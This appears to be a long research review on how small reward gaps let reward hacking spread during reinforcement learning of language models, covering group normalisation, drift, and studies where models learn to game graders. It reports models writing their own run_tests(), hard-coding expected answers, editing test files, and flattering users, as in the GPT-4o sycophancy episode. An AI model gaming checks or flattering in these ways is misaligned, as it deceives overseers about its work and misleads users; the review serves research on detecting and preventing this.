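On a task with pass-or-fail grading, the effect of a 0.01 gap depends on whether the attempts in a group get different grades. If half of them pass, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and dividing by it makes the gap worth only 0.02. If they all pass or all fail, the gap is the only difference in reward, and the division scales it up to a full-sized update. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick used one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all right or all wrong. With pure pass-or-fail rewards, the model learns nothing from those groups. If a tiny bonus is added for some habit, any of those groups that includes attempts with and without the habit produces a full-sized update in the habit's favour.

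Some developers discard groups in which every attempt had the same outcome. In Yu's experiment, this prevented the collapse, and accuracy rose to 75%. But the filter has to be based on whether the answers were correct. When Yu filtered on total reward instead, the length penalty gave failed attempts different rewards, so nearly every group of failures passed the filter, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Normalisation also changes the comparison between rare, large gaps and frequent, small ones. In the earlier example, a loophole is worth half a point in 20 of every 1,000 coding episodes and flattery is worth 0.01 in every chat episode, so both have an average advantage of 0.01. If the two habits start equally common, the plain gradient pushes them equally hard, because only the product of *f* and *d* matters. With group normalisation, if honest coding attempts pass half the time, the standard deviation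 is 0.5 and the loophole's gap becomes 1 on 2% of tasks, or 0.02 on average. If chat scores otherwise vary by about 0.1, flattery's gap becomes 0.1 on every task, which gives flattery five times the push. If chat scores varied by 0.5, the two pushes would be equal.

The cancellation also stops working when the gap is very small. GRPO programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a gap far below that constant gets a weaker push. In Wang's experiments the constant was one millionth, so a reward difference had to be tiny for this to help.

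### What the two-option calculation leaves out

A real model can write an exploit in many ways, and honest code in many more. Each variant therefore starts with very little probability, which slows the change in behaviour if the model has to learn each one separately. In Rad and colleagues' equations, behaviour initially changes ten times more slowly with ten equally likely honest variants and ten equally likely exploits than with one of each. In practice the slowdown should be smaller, because a network probably treats similar variants alike.

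Real models also train on many prompts with one shared set of weights. Reward for special-casing 1900 can make the model more likely to special-case a failing input in an unrelated program, so an exploit that is rare on one task can become more common there because it is rewarded on tasks where it is already common. Corrections can spread in the same way. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that an exploit with a higher starting rate doesn't always take over earlier, although it always does in the two-option calculation.

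Barzdukas and colleagues went beyond a single prompt by deriving an equation of the same form for a model that picks one of several complete policies and follows it on every task. The gap in that equation is the difference in reward averaged over all the training tasks. Between a policy that exploits the signal and one that pursues the intended goal, this gap is the average advantage, *f* × *d*.

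They also built such a model by teaching a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels. The researchers designed this model to split into two policies, and an ordinary model won't divide so cleanly. But their result shows that reward on one kind of task can select a disposition that governs behaviour on another.

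The calculation also ignores two common methods of limiting how far training changes a model. Clipping limits how much a single update can change the probability of an attempt. Rad and colleagues found that it hardly affects the average course of training when the steps are small. A KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, has a larger effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with such a penalty settles at a fixed success rate higher than the starting model's. In Rad and colleagues' version, the exploit's probability likewise stops rising when the effect of the penalty balances that of the reward. If the reward gap is small relative to the other variation in reward, this can happen close to the starting probability, so an exploit that starts rare stays rare however long training continues.

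## When is an advantage too small to stand out from chance?

The formulas for takeover time assume that an exploit occurring once in 10,000 attempts contributes slightly to every update. But a real update uses a limited number of attempts, so most updates would contain no exploit. Whether the model tries the exploit during an update therefore depends on chance, and any reward the exploit earns is also noisy.

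### An exploit has to occur before reward can strengthen it

Suppose each training step uses 256 attempts and the starting rate *p0* is 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 256 contains the exploit is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^256 ≈ 2.5%

so about 39 steps in 40 do nothing for it. Over 400 steps the model makes 102,400 attempts, and about ten of them contain the exploit if its rate stays the same. It is almost certain to turn up at least once. If *p0* is 1 in a million, the expected number falls to 0.1, and about 90% of runs finish without a single occurrence.

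If the model never tries the exploit during a run, it doesn't matter whether the exploit would have earned an extra 0.01 or an extra 1, because reward directly strengthens only what the model tries. An untried exploit can become more likely only indirectly, for example if reward strengthens a general habit of special-casing difficult inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the exploit works on every task. If only 1% of tasks have the loophole, the expected number of rewarded occurrences in 400 steps falls from ten to 0.1.

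For some models the starting rate is effectively zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, notes that a model too weak to produce the output that triggers a grader's mistake can't exploit that mistake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that a model that can produce the exploit may still get only ten tries in a run, and may stop trying it if the grader happens to catch the first few. This is one reason identical training runs can start hacking at different times, as Deng and colleagues found.

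### How many episodes does a small gap need?

Suppose the model flatters often enough that sampling isn't an obstacle. Flattery raises an answer's reward by *g* = 0.005 on average, and rewards also vary by chance from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of *s* = 0.5.

After *n* answers, flattery has earned about *gn* extra reward, while chance has typically moved the total by about *s*√*n*. After 100 answers, the gain from flattery is 0.5 and the typical effect of chance is 5, so the gain is invisible. After a million answers the gain is 5,000 and the effect of chance is only 500. The two are equal when

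*n* = (*s*/*g*)²

which here is 10,000 answers. At that point, flattery would be ahead in about 84% of runs. It takes four times as many answers to raise that to about 98%.

The estimate of 10,000 answers counts only flattering ones and assumes that the average reward for answers without flattery is already known. If the model flatters in one answer out of ten, it must generate about 100,000 answers to produce that many.

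The smallest reward gap that stands out from chance after *n* episodes is about *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of reward per episode. If *s* is 0.5, that gap is 0.005 after 10,000 episodes and 0.0005 after a million. Selection acts on smaller gaps too, with no minimum size, because each update combines a small average push from the gap with a larger random push, and the random pushes mostly cancel over many updates.

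The relevant noise is often smaller than the overall variation in reward. If a model always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, but attempts at the same task all earn the same reward. Algorithms that compare attempts at the same task, such as GRPO, remove this variation. If the standard deviation among attempts at the same task is 0.1, a gap of 0.005 needs only 400 attempts to stand out from chance.

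GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't make a gap any clearer within a group, because it magnifies the gap and the noise equally.

More episodes average out only random noise. If a grader always scores longer answers slightly higher, that error remains part of the reward gap however many episodes there are.

### The same average gap, concentrated in a few episodes

An average advantage of 0.005 can also come from a gap of 0.5 in 1% of episodes. If the model can recognise those episodes, the gap stands out from chance after far fewer of them than if the advantage were spread evenly. With the same noise of 0.5, the gap equals the noise after (0.5/0.5)² = 1 relevant episode.

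| Gap where it applies | Share of episodes | Relevant episodes until gap equals noise | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1 | 100 |

Meeting the stricter 98% standard takes four relevant episodes, or about 400 in total, for the concentrated gap and 40,000 for the diffuse gap. In general, concentrating the same average advantage in a fraction *f* of episodes makes it stand out 1/*f* times sooner.

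The difference arises because noise in the other 99% of episodes has little effect on a behaviour that doesn't occur there. In the leap-year task, the habit of special-casing a failing test affects what the model writes only when a test keeps failing. On tasks where every test passes, luck should therefore do little to strengthen or weaken the habit.

This benefit disappears if the model can't recognise the relevant episodes. Suppose a model searches for loopholes in every task and finds one in 1% of them. Training then has to compare two general ways of working whose rewards vary by chance in every episode, and it again needs about 10,000 episodes to tell them apart.

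We can reasonably expect random variation to hide an advantage that is spread thinly across tasks if rewards vary a lot between attempts at the same task and training is short. A small average advantage alone doesn't justify that expectation. For example, a loophole worth half a point in one task out of 100 has an average advantage of only 0.005 points per task, but once the model starts trying it, a few successes are enough to show that it earns more reward.

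### Selection and drift in population genetics

Population geneticists have a precise version of the idea that chance can overwhelm a small advantage. Genes become more or less common partly because of selection and partly because of genetic drift, the luck of which individuals happen to reproduce. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance that a gene eventually spreads to everyone. For a gene with a constant advantage *a* and a starting frequency *p*, in a population of *N* breeding individuals, it is

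(1 − e^(−4*Nap*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Na*))

Each individual carries two copies of the gene, so a single new mutant copy in a population of *N* individuals starts at a frequency of 1/(2*N*). If it has no advantage, its chance of taking over is also 1/(2*N*). If it has a small advantage *a* and the population is large, its chance is about 2*a*. A new mutant with a 1% advantage therefore has only about a 2% chance of taking over. Otherwise it is lost by chance, usually while it is still rare.

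Whether an advantage matters depends on the size of the population. Among 1,000 individuals, the 1% advantage raises the gene's chance of spreading to the whole population from 0.05% to 2%, a fortyfold increase. Among 10 individuals, the same advantage raises that chance only from 5% to 6%.

In 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta built the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution on this effect. Many mutations are slightly harmful, and selection reliably removes them only when the harm is greater than about 1/*N*, where *N* is strictly the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift). Below that threshold, whether a mutation spreads or disappears depends mostly on chance.

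Noise in survival and reproduction that isn't inherited makes drift stronger. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, a study of organisms whose cells sometimes make proteins incorrectly, models this effect by dividing the population size *N* by 1 + *e*², where *e* is the standard deviation of fitness divided by its average. When the standard deviation equals the average, the effective population size is half of *N*.

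A larger population doesn't always help a small advantage stand out from chance. When Kimura let the advantage vary at random from one generation to the next, a gene that was beneficial on average could disappear even from a very large population if its average advantage was less than half the variance. In one example, a gene that starts at a frequency of 1%, with an average advantage of a tenth of the variance, has about a 3% chance of taking over. The equivalent in training would be a grader flaw that models could exploit to raise their reward in some batches, but that would lower it in others. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't average out this variation, though a wider mix of tasks in each batch would.

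### Where the comparison with training breaks down

Training has no breeding population, but something can play the part of *N*. Adding random reward noise to the replicator rule gives Kimura's formula again, with 4*Na* replaced by

2*Bg* / (*ηs*²)

where *B* is the number of attempts per update and *η* sets the size of the step. Larger batches and smaller steps both act like a larger population, because both average over more attempts before behaviour changes much.

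Suppose *B* = 256, *η* = 0.01, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.005, so the expression comes to about 1,000. A behaviour that starts in 1 of 10,000 attempts then has about a 10% chance of eventually taking over, while one that starts in 1 of 10 is almost certain to. Raising the gap *g* to 0.5 makes the rare behaviour almost certain to take over too. Drift therefore mostly eliminates behaviours that are both rare at the start and only slightly better rewarded.

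Kimura's formula sets no time limit, however. With these numbers, the common behaviour would need about 44,000 updates to reach half of all attempts, and a training run might end well before that. If it did, the length of training would matter more than drift for a common behaviour with a tiny gap.

A gene that disappears from a population stays gone until the same mutation happens again, but a language model normally gives every possible output some probability, so an exploit that has become rarer by chance can still come back. But it may become so rare that the model never produces it again in that training run.

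Reward on one task can change behaviour on others, and *Physics of RL* includes this effect in its toy model. Its example is reasoning about how to get reward, which competes with habits specific to each environment. If this reasoning gets more reward on average and transfers at least as well as the habits, adding varied environments makes the reasoning more likely to dominate. In the simulations, even a pattern that was very rare at first could come to dominate if there were enough environments.

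That would help a general disposition to exploit, whose advantage is spread across many environments, more than a habit that works in only one. The model comes with a warning against taking its details seriously, and nobody has yet measured its transfer rates in a large training run.

### What happens when reward is pure chance?

Researchers have trained models on rewards that contain no information. If a coin toss decides the reward for every attempt, no behaviour has an advantage, so the average push towards any behaviour should be about zero, but the results have been surprisingly varied.

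In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Before this training, the model wrote out code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Training with uninformative or misleading rewards raised that share to over 90%. Models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families often gained nothing from such rewards.

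Shao and colleagues attributed the change to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Rare tokens reach the limit sooner, so even random rewards could favour whatever the model already does often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off. They found that clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but less variety didn't reliably lead to better answers.

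They argue that stronger models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a coin toss to reward. A distilled Llama model did improve from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. But the argument better explains why random reward does less harm to strong models than why it helps them, because in their equations random reward does not push the model toward or away from correct answers on average.

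The test problems may also have been in the models' earlier training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the test format probably lowered the Qwen model's initial score, so part of the improvement may just be the model adjusting to the format.

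Memorised answers can't explain all the gains from random reward, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper applied random reward to versions of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its original training. One version started at 13.5% accuracy, and after 500 steps, four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The average gain across all eight was 26.8 points. But across twelve versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

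Mao and colleagues also gave two versions of the model the same saved attempts with the same random rewards. On one set of attempts, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. So the same noise can move one model much further than another. The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one version's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy never rose above 23%.

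According to *Checking the Checkers*, the cause is still unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that clipping alone is a poor explanation. All the accounts give a large role to what the model could already nearly do, which matters for exploits too. None of these experiments measured exploits, but a habit that rises from 65% to over 90% without an informative reward could just as well be undesirable.

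A real reward gap produces much more consistent results. When Mao and colleagues trained the earlier version, which started at 2.5% accuracy, on correct rewards, every run ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. Random rewards raised its accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. An exploit that spreads in a single run may have spread by luck, but luck becomes a poor explanation if it spreads in run after run with different random seeds. Even then, a developer would need a comparison run with random rewards to tell whether the reward favoured the exploit, because a model's existing tendencies could push every run in the same direction.

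## How fast do rare exploits spread in controlled training runs?

Deng and colleagues trained small language models on programming puzzles 325 times to see when the models would start to cheat. The two models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, had 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and made more than 19.3 million attempts in total. Because the researchers knew the loophole in each grader, they could count the exploits at every training step.

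In most of the runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would check the solution, but didn't include it. A model could write its own run_tests(), and the grader would accept a pass from it. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, plus 3 more if it solved the puzzle or passed the model's own tests. So the exploit added 3 points only on puzzles that the model would otherwise fail.

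Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the loophole. Onset varied a lot even when only the random seed changed. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times on the larger model, then used the median onset from five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, so one run without onset is weak evidence that the next will go as long without it.

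### Forecasting the onset

To do better, the researchers built a simulator called SimHack. It ignores the network's weights and keeps three probabilities for each puzzle: that an attempt is correct, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does neither. The starting values come from attempts that the model makes before training. SimHack then repeats a short loop:

1. Take the puzzles that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw random outcomes from their probabilities.
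2. Score each outcome against the others on the same puzzle, as GRPO does.
3. Use those scores to shift the probabilities on every puzzle, including puzzles outside the current batch.

SimHack learns from real training runs how strongly an outcome on one puzzle affects the others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onsets.

The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for the eight recipes on the larger one. Its average error was 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs. The ten small runs together cost less than three large ones.

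One recipe, which used less than half the usual learning rate, makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are. Both predicted its onset with no error, probably because the runs ended before cheating became common and so were all assigned the same final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for real runs.

SimHack is accurate even though it leaves out the model's goals, which suggests that, at least for this loophole, the timing depends mainly on what the model tries and how the grader rewards it.

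### What changes the onset

Cheating took over in fewer steps when the models made more attempts at each puzzle. Deng and colleagues point out that extra attempts make a rare exploit more likely to turn up. Group normalisation should also help the exploit spread, because the reward for a lone exploit can be 7.9 standard deviations above the average in a group of 64 attempts, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16. But a step with groups of 64 also includes four times as many attempts, so cheating may take over in fewer steps without taking over in fewer attempts.

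The order of the puzzles also mattered. Starting with the easiest ones, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. The researchers suggest this happens because the hard puzzles come late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. That fits the formulas, in which hard tasks favour exploits.

They then used SimHack to choose four puzzle orders that looked likely to delay cheating, and trained real models on them. Cheating began 96.6% later on average than with four other, more ordinary orders, and the models wrote correct code slightly more often before it began. All eight orders used the same puzzles and the same flawed grader, so the loophole was equally available. The average advantage alone therefore can't predict when a model will start to exploit it. The delay is only useful if training stops before cheating begins.

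A higher starting rate didn't always bring an earlier onset, perhaps because the models also differ in how often they solve the puzzles honestly and how readily they reuse a trick from one puzzle on another.

A second loophole shows why it matters whether a trick carries over from one problem to another. The prompt included a few example tests and asked for minimal code that passed them, and the grader accepted code that passed only those examples. Most of the wrong code that passed contained ordinary mistakes. A much smaller share hard-coded the answers, such as a program for counting ways to colour a grid that returned the expected number for each example grid and 0 for any other. Hard-coding still came to dominate training, because it works on both grid and string puzzles, while a particular mistake about grids doesn't help with strings.

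### Demonstrations, warning signs and biased judges

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file that held the puzzle and the file that tested the answer, so they could cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. Khalifa and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had documented this kind of tampering in production training.

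Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the game. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. These were all the solutions that had passed the test, and about 1.2% of them, or roughly 190, passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat.

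After this imitation stage, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, most started cheating within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were cheating in over 96% of attempts by the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly cheated at all and solved about 78% of the puzzles, so a starting rate too low to notice can determine how a run ends.

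They also tried reducing the reward for the exploit, which had equalled the reward for an honest solution. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat earned 0.75, an honest solution earned 1 and a failure earned 0. Cheating still earned far more than failing, but it fell below 20% of attempts, and larger penalties suppressed it faster. Even a modest deduction was enough to make honest solutions earn more than cheats whenever the model could find them.

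Warning signs may also appear before cheating becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems with three loopholes in the tests. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any answer. The researchers defined onset as the point where at least 25% of attempts were exploits at two checkpoints in a row, which was around step 164.

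Throughout training, they also showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what made that possible. The share of solutions for which the model gave strong answers to all three questions passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps before the onset. The 35% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the exact lead is too. But the measure helped predict later cheating even while cheating was rare. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of attempts were exploits, the exploit rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

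The researchers then copied the model at about step 180 and trained the copy with an accurate grader for 80 steps. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its answers to the three questions barely changed. When they restored the flawed grader, the exploit rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues see this as evidence that the model had kept its ability to exploit the tests. That seems plausible, but under any of the growth laws, a model that already cheats in 3% of attempts would reach 25% sooner than one that starts from a lower rate. It would be fairer to compare the 22 steps with the number the original run took to get from 3% to 25%.

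Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of grader, an AI judge that scores answers against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions or follow writing instructions, and added a bonus of 0.5 when the model showed an irrelevant habit, such as praising its own answer. They count reward hacking as starting at the step when the bonus adds roughly 0.1 to the average reward and the habit appears in roughly 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers.

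Six of the eight combinations of task and habit reached an onset, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. Onset came sooner for habits that already appeared in good answers. Early in training, polite closing phrases were about equally common in good and bad medical answers, and their onset came at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and its onsets came at steps 460 and 478. The researchers suggest that reward for good answers also strengthens whatever habits come with them. However, rarity could explain some of the difference, and they suspect it kept the other two combinations from reaching an onset.

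| Study | Model and task | What counts as onset | Steps to onset | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, number game, after imitating o4-mini | Cheating becomes visible | Within 100 | Over 96% of attempts |
| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, programming problems | 25% of attempts at two checkpoints in a row | About 164 | About 65% of attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, medical questions, bonus for a stock phrase | Bonus and habit both reach a threshold | 91 | 60% of answers by step 111 |
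| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, writing instructions, bonus for a three-part format | Bonus and habit both reach a threshold | 301 | 30% of answers by step 311 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the studies use different thresholds and a training step can contain very different numbers of attempts.

### A leaky grader that the models didn't learn to exploit

Researchers planted most of the loopholes in these experiments, and a single trick worked on many tasks. Zhang instead studied tests that people already use to train models, taken from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 exercises for 400 steps, in five runs with the original tests and five with a much stricter set of about 100 tests per exercise. Zhang also fixed the main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick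 a flattering result afterwards.

On 77 of the 250 exercises, the original tests accepted at least one of the untrained model's programs that the stricter tests rejected. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than models trained on the stricter ones.

But the models didn't learn to exploit the leaks more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. On new exercises, the models trained with leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points. The share also didn't grow in models with 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters from two other families.

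The leak may also have been smaller than it looks. Zhang checked all 2,821 of the Qwen model's suspect programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the stricter tests.

Zhang ran the two other models for 800 steps in case 400 were too few. Some exploits do take longer than 400 steps to appear, as self-praise did in the study by Wang and colleagues. But the share of errors among rewarded programs still didn't grow in Zhang's longer runs. This result is stronger for the DeepSeek model than for the Llama model, where the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

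The models' small size can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to exploit its grader. But a larger model might recognise leaks that a small one can't. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to judge the small models' programs without running them. Given one wrong program that had passed and one correct program, it would rank the wrong one as more suspect about 89% of the time. For its own programs, the figure was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The two sets of programs differed, but the result suggests that a capable model can't always detect when it has benefited from a leak.

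A better explanation is that the errors had no trick in common. On the exercise with the largest persistent leak, Zhang found 55 wrong programs that had been rewarded, and no two were the same. A wrong program that passed also received the same reward as a correct one, so when a group contained both, training strengthened both equally. Wrong programs got all the reward in about 12% of the groups where anything passed. But each of those errors was useful on perhaps one exercise in 250, so rewarding it did little to encourage errors elsewhere.

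*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, supports this explanation. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and tried many training set-ups on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Exploitation grew very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a smaller model from the same family readily learned a single exploit that worked on every puzzle.

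But a variety of loopholes doesn't protect every model. EleutherAI also trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without instructions to cheat, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new problems, while Qwen3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. For a model that generalises like GPT-OSS, many small, unrelated loopholes may work more like one large one, which would raise its divergence rate *f*.

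### Do the simple formulas fit?

The growth laws' predictions differ most for rare exploits. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, provides a rough test. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. It repeated the experiment with words that the model initially used more or less often.

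The table compares the measured time to reach half of all stories with the time each growth law predicts. These laws don't give the speed of a real run, so each column of predictions is scaled to match the measured result for "forgotten".

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Measured steps to 50% | Replicator rule | Group-normalised rule, very large groups | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
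| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 150 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 29 | 88 | 430 |

The group-normalised rule comes closest overall. The replicator rule works well for "midnight" but greatly overestimates how fast the rarest words spread, while the plain gradient greatly underestimates it. This is weak evidence for any exact formula, because the lowest starting rates correspond to only one, two or three appearances in 640 stories. The words also differ in how well they suit the task: a "copper key" fits easily into a forest story, but the model had to write a different sort of story to include "Tuesday".

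Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits spread slowly but are never safe. Its results support this for exploits as rare as about 1 in 640, but a much rarer one might never appear in a 100-step run.

The curves have the shape the formulas predict. In Prime Intellect's runs, the rewarded word stayed rare for a while and then rose from near zero to about half of all answers in roughly 20 steps. A developer who checked the model only every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

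As expected, the exploit also spread faster when the honest task was so hard or so easy that honest work produced few differences in reward. In another set of runs, the model had to follow a list of writing rules, and the secret word was "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the model got credit only for following every rule, which it almost never managed, and after 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which it always followed. It took 77 steps when the model got partial credit on seven rules and so could keep improving.

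Wang and colleagues varied the bonus to test the effect of the reward gap's size. Their measure of onset depends partly on how much bonus the model earns, which a larger bonus automatically raises. Comparing how long each habit took to appear in 20% of answers is therefore safer.

| Bonus | Steps until 20% of medical answers used the stock phrase | Further steps to 60% | Steps until 20% of writing answers used the three-part format | Further steps to 30% |
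|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 29 | 171 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 18 | 171 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 20 | 169 | 143 |

If speed were proportional to the reward gap, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 would cut these times by 70%. The stock phrase reached 20% about 42% sooner, while the format reached it only two steps sooner. This is much closer to what group normalisation should produce, since normalisation cancels much of the gap's size. Wang and colleagues attribute the format's slow growth to its difficulty, which a larger bonus doesn't reduce. Even when they asked Qwen3-4B to use the format, it succeeded only 66% of the time.

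The simple formulas do worst at predicting where exploitation stops. Without a KL penalty, they predict that a behaviour that always earns more will take over completely, whatever its starting rate, but exploitation in Beigi and colleagues' model levelled off at about 65%. Khalifa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 2,000 solutions to imitate, and varied how many of them cheated. Cheating later levelled off at about 19% of attempts when 5% of the solutions cheated, and at around 50% when 10% or 20% did, although the game, the grader and the reward for cheating were the same.

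## How fast have flattery and other rewarded habits grown?

In most of the controlled coding runs, an exploit turned a fail into a pass. Graders can also give a little extra reward wherever a trait such as agreement or a playful tone appears. OpenAI has described two habits that grew this way in ChatGPT, but it says much more about how common they became than about how much reward they earned.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

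On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had recognised the problem, and that night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

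OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed in training. The company scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. A thumbs-down, for example, usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

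Changing the weights of reward signals can make training favor flattery instead of discouraging it, even when the rewards involved are small. In a made-up example, the main signal deducts 0.02 for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 0.1. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.008 per answer. If the thumbs signal has 20%, flattery raises it by 0.004.

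GPT-4o's flattery probably grew within a few months of work at most, since OpenAI had released five major updates in the year since the model's launch, but nobody has published the number of training steps. The few days between release and withdrawal show only how long OpenAI took to notice the flattery, because the model had learned it before anyone outside the company used it.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for flattery. Its other tests of behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The user trial was a weak safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward signal used. Flattering answers that earned a higher reward would therefore tend to do well in the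 trial too.

OpenAI didn't publish how often the model flattered before and after the update, or how much reward flattery gained, so we can't use the episode to estimate the smallest reward gap that matters. It does show that an unmeasured gap was large enough to change a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more numbers, for ChatGPT's habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

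A rise of 175% means the word became 2.75 times as common, but it may still have been rare. If one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before, fewer than three in 10,000 did afterwards. OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming at the time.

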